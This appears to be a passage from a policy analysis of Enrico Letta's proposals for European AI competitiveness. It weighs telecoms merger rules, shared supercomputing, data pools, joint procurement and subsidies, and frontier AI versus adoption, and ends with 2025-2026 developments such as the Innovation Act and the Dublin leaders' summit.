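Parliament has yet to settle its position. René Repasi, who also opposed the new rules for small investors, is steering the proposal through, and his draft report runs to 151 pages. At the end of October, Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) described obstacles that made adoption by year-end difficult, and a day later Euronews ran a headline asking whether the plan was really dying over workers' rights. EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026) for early November mentions no vote on EU Inc., and neither does its round-up of the second session that month.

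To meet the deadline, Parliament would therefore have to adopt a position and reach a deal with the Council within weeks, which looks very unlikely. On the Council's timetable, a law that entered into force in July 2027 would apply from April 2029, five years after Letta presented his report.

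## Larger firms, shared computing and joint public money

An AI company with willing investors and a convenient legal form still needs computing power, data and customers. Letta wants European governments to jointly supply more of these, and competition authorities to let some companies grow larger. His critics doubt that public money can achieve this, and some also doubt that Europe should try to replace American AI.

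### Telecoms mergers

Before an authority judges a merger, it defines the relevant market, meaning the products and places among which customers can realistically choose. In telecoms, Letta wants that place to be the whole EU. This can change the result completely. Imagine that two Portuguese mobile operators, each with 30% of the country's customers, want to merge. Authorities often measure concentration by squaring every company's percentage share and adding up the squares. A merger between companies with shares a and b raises that total by:

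(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

In Portugal the rise is 2 × 30 × 30, or 1,800 points, which would concern any authority. Across the EU the rise is only about 1 point, because each operator has about 0.7% of customers.

A customer in Lisbon can't switch to a Polish network that has no masts in Portugal. CER objects that, to treat telecoms as a single European market, the Commission would have to ignore the barriers that exist and assume that a foreign operator would move in if a merged company raised its prices. If the rules then stayed national, consumers would pay more "for nothing". CER wants EU leaders to create a European telecoms market before they ask authorities to assume that it exists.

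Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, also rejected the idea that larger operators invest more. "We have nothing to suggest that a more consolidated market invests more," she said, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's summary of the report. Pekanov (2024), in *The Future of the EU Single Market Report*, cites work by the economist Thomas Philippon on the United States, where competition in broadband and mobile services has declined over 20 years and customers pay more than in other industrialised countries.

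Wolters Kluwer's *A Competition Lawyer's Digest of the Letta Report* suggests that Letta could mean mergers between operators from different countries, which are less risky. If a Portuguese operator bought a Polish one, neither country would lose a competitor. But authorities have little reason to block such a deal under the existing approach, so Letta's change would mostly help the mergers that worry CER. The lack of common rules, for instance on radio frequencies, is what discourages cross-border deals. Letta wants a single spectrum policy by 2027 and a European regulator working alongside the national ones. But CER points out that he leaves the auctions to governments, and that the EU's past attempts to make governments coordinate spectrum policy failed.

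Letta says that not every company or market needs to be bigger, that Europe's economy depends on links between large and small firms, and that no company may grow by undermining fair competition. He also says that fair competition should not leave European markets to foreign giants that enjoy favourable rules at home. CER sees an unresolved conflict in his position, because he praises EU digital laws meant to stop very large firms from controlling data and other resources, but elsewhere suggests that bigger is better.

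AI developers would gain little directly from any of this, because no authority is blocking a merger between two European model developers on the grounds that they are national companies.

### Supercomputers and data

Letta supports public investment in cloud computing for AI models and wants the EU to prioritize shared supercomputer networks. The EU already has EuroHPC, which *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) describes as a public-private consortium that pools supercomputing resources.

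Bruegel argues that EuroHPC's centralised public management suits academic research better than AI start-ups, which need specialised processors and capacity they can expand quickly. A physicist can apply for computing time months ahead and wait for a committee to decide, but a start-up that signs a large customer may need twice as many chips within days, and for as long as the customer stays.

The EU has dealt with part of this complaint. In 2024 it changed EuroHPC's rules to allow "AI factories", centres with AI supercomputers that start-ups can use, and by October 2025 it had selected 19. They give small companies somewhere to train and test models, but a company with paying customers will probably still rent from a commercial cloud. The Commission's larger plan is for seven "gigafactories", each combining advanced processors, cloud services and connectivity. That plan is not yet fully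 under way, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Letta also wants common data pools in important sectors, and his main example is health. Under the European Health Data Space, patients can take their records from one provider to another, and researchers can apply to use health data from across the EU. The case for pooling is strong because a company developing a tool to detect a rare cancer might find 40 suitable cases in one country and 2,000 in all 27 member states.

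It is less clear that national borders keep data apart. Bruegel says there are few restrictions on moving data within the EU, and that the real obstacle is companies keeping data to themselves. A tractor manufacturer in Bavaria, for example, may refuse to share its data with a start-up next door. Bruegel also blames EU law, since the Data Act gives device manufacturers exclusive rights to license data and set its price. This is one of the places where Letta's general diagnosis fits badly, because the manufacturer could still refuse even if every border were removed.

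He proposes a European Knowledge Commons for publicly funded research. Citizens, researchers and businesses could use this digital platform to find results, data sets and teaching materials. Science|Business' *High-profile report urges EU to create 'fifth freedom'* (2024) says it is unclear how this would differ from the European Open Science Cloud, which has similar goals. The EOSC Association, which runs the Cloud, seems to agree. Its *Why EOSC is pivotal for European competitiveness* (2024) says its ambition is to create this commons, and promises well-described research data that companies could use to train AI models. It cites a Commission estimate that poorly organised research data costs Europe more than €10 billion a year.

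Bruegel says the commons contains nothing new and asks how open sharing would fit with the need to reward companies for research they hope to patent. CER makes a similar point about intellectual property. The objection is weaker for data sets that taxpayers have already paid for, which are the focus of Letta's platform, than for research that companies fund themselves. But the commons would therefore do little to increase private research, where Europe is weakest.

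The EU planned a European Research Area Act for late 2026 to establish the fifth freedom, according to *The ERA Act* by the EESC, an EU advisory body representing employers, workers and other groups. Universities have asked for a legal basis that would remove national obstacles to the movement of knowledge. Christian Ehler, a member of the European Parliament who works on research policy, worries instead that politicians will decide in advance which technologies researchers should pursue.

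### Public purchasing and national subsidies

Governments can help a young company by buying from it. A contract brings in revenue without diluting the founders' ownership, and a company that sells to one hospital can use it as a reference when approaching the next. Letta calls buying innovation, especially in green and digital technologies, potentially one of the most important ways to support start-ups and scale-ups. He wants public buyers in different countries to form a more integrated market. According to Pekanov, the report also proposes rethinking the habit of awarding contracts to the lowest bidder.

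Letta uses defence as his example of what goes wrong. He writes that around 80% of what Europeans spent on equipment while supporting Ukraine went to non-European suppliers, whereas the United States bought around 80% of its equipment at home. If the same reasoning led a city to buy a European AI translation system that was worse than an American one, its residents would get worse translations and the European developer would have less reason to improve.

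EU law generally forbids governments to subsidise their own companies, but the Commission allowed broad exceptions during the pandemic and the energy crisis, and again when American subsidies threatened to draw investment away. Rich countries could make more use of these exceptions. Pekanov compares each country's share of subsidies between March 2022 and June 2023 with its share of the EU economy, and finds that a few countries dominated.

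Letta would enforce the ban more strictly and require governments to pay "a portion" of their national funding into EU-wide projects. If the portion were 10%, a government with €10 billion for its own industry would contribute €1 billion, and one with €200 million would contribute €20 million. Companies from both countries could benefit from the common money. Letta wants to build on the IPCEI, an existing type of project in which governments and companies from several countries voluntarily invest together in research and early industrial production.

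CER likes the proposal but doubts that governments will accept it. France and Germany can outspend everyone else and would be giving up that advantage, while the Netherlands and Sweden dislike both national and EU subsidies. Governments might also take the money back through the choice of projects. Pekanov notes that the EU's pandemic recovery fund was supposed to give priority to cross-border investment, but most countries chose domestic projects because these were easier.

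### Building frontier AI or spreading its use

The main disagreement is over whether Europe should spend its limited money on frontier AI (the most capable models and the computers that train them) or on getting its companies to use AI that already exists. Letta wants both. CER thinks pursuing frontier AI could hinder adoption, because European firms would find it harder to innovate without foreign digital services. It cites Europe's poor record in copying American payment systems, search engines and cloud computing, and recommends spreading foreign technology through the economy and building on it.

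Bruegel is less confident about relying on applications for income. It observes that European AI start-ups have teamed up with American platforms to get computing power, data and access to customers. A start-up that builds on someone else's model can make money, but the model's owner can raise its fees or launch a competing product.

Supporters of building AI differ on what to build. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers" pool data, expert labelling and the first, most expensive stage of training, then bet on promising areas where they don't need to match the largest spenders. The *Public AI Policy Brief* from Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, recommends that the EU support a family of open-source models under democratic control, as a shared base for applications in the public interest.

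Letta's best argument for building is security. If foreign companies supply the models that run Europe's hospitals and power grids, a foreign government may be able to cut them off. We can treat a European model as insurance, worth having if:

p × L × s > C

Here p is the chance of losing access in a given year, L is the resulting damage, s is the share of that damage a European substitute would prevent, and C is the yearly cost of keeping the substitute. The EU's GDP is roughly €18 trillion. If losing access would cost 1% of GDP and has a 5% chance of happening each year, a substitute that prevents half the damage is worth €4.5 billion a year. With a 1% chance, it is worth €0.9 billion. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows p with any confidence.

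Still, the formula helps clarify the dispute. L grows as more companies depend on AI, so Letta's worry becomes more serious if Europe follows CER's advice and succeeds. A substitute also doesn't have to be the best model to be useful in an emergency. A company that has downloaded an open model can keep running it on computers in Europe whatever the model's developer later decides. Security may therefore be a better argument for European data centres than for a European rival to the leading American models, although the data centres would still need foreign chips.

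### Europe's position in 2025 and 2026

Bruegel's criticism about money has held up very well. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta made about $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, much of it in data centres for AI. The Commission's InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion over several years, including €20 billion for gigafactories. At their 2025 rate, the four companies spend €20 billion in about three weeks. The comparison is a little unfair, since their total includes warehouses and some data centres in Europe, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

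European model developers are also short of money compared with their American competitors. Mistral's €1.7 billion round in September 2025 was very large for Europe, but the American developer Anthropic raised $13 billion that same month. Aleph Alpha, once Germany's main hope, switched in 2024 from competing on large models to helping companies and governments use AI. *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the European Council acknowledged, in a note prepared for its November 2026 meeting in Dublin, that providers outside Europe supply key computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models.

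Adoption has gone better. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. More than half of large companies used it, but only about one in six small ones did. This rise supports CER's view that European companies can adopt AI without waiting for European models. The figures don't measure how much companies gained, because one that uses a chatbot to draft letters counts the same as one that has redesigned its production. Four in five companies still reported no use at all, and many of these probably need advice and trained staff more than a new supercomputer.

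The dispute about the AI Act is harder to settle. Bruegel predicted in 2024 that the act would impose considerable costs on small developers and might make it harder for them to get training data. The prediction about costs is reasonable, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Legal work costing €200,000 takes a tenth of a start-up's €2 million budget but is trivial for Google. However, the rules for general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those for high-risk systems. In doing so it conceded that companies needed more time, but it didn't show what compliance costs them. Europe was also behind before the act applied, so the act can't explain that earlier gap. Letta claims that rules alone won't produce innovation. Repealing them wouldn't be enough either, because that wouldn't supply chips or capital.

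### The Innovation Act and the Dublin summit

The Commission's latest plan is closer to Letta's ideas on purchasing than to those on computing. On 9 September 2026 it proposed an Innovation Act meant to keep start-ups from leaving Europe, with up to €10.2 billion available for innovation, according to *Il nuovo piano UE per non lasciarsi scappare le startup* (Magenta, 2026). An accompanying revision of public procurement rules would simplify procedures. This seems a sensible use of a limited sum, because €10 billion buys very little at the frontier of AI but could provide many small companies with their first large order.

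EU leaders held their first strategic discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his warnings about AI, joined them. The leaders discussed building AI capacity, spreading the use of AI, jobs, children's rights, cybersecurity and safety. António Costa, the president of the European Council, said that catching up would take substantial new funding and pointed to the proposed European Competitiveness Fund in the next long-term budget. The leaders did not specify in their account how governments and private investors would share the cost.

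That budget runs from 2028 to 2034, and Stanciuc reports that a fight between governments over its competitiveness spending has delayed the gigafactories. So CER's doubts about joint public money also remain valid, even though the subject has become much more urgent since 2024. An EU envoy has warned that Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up. If so, most or all of that time will have passed before money from the next budget begins to arrive. The leaders are due to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, at Alden Biesen in Belgium.
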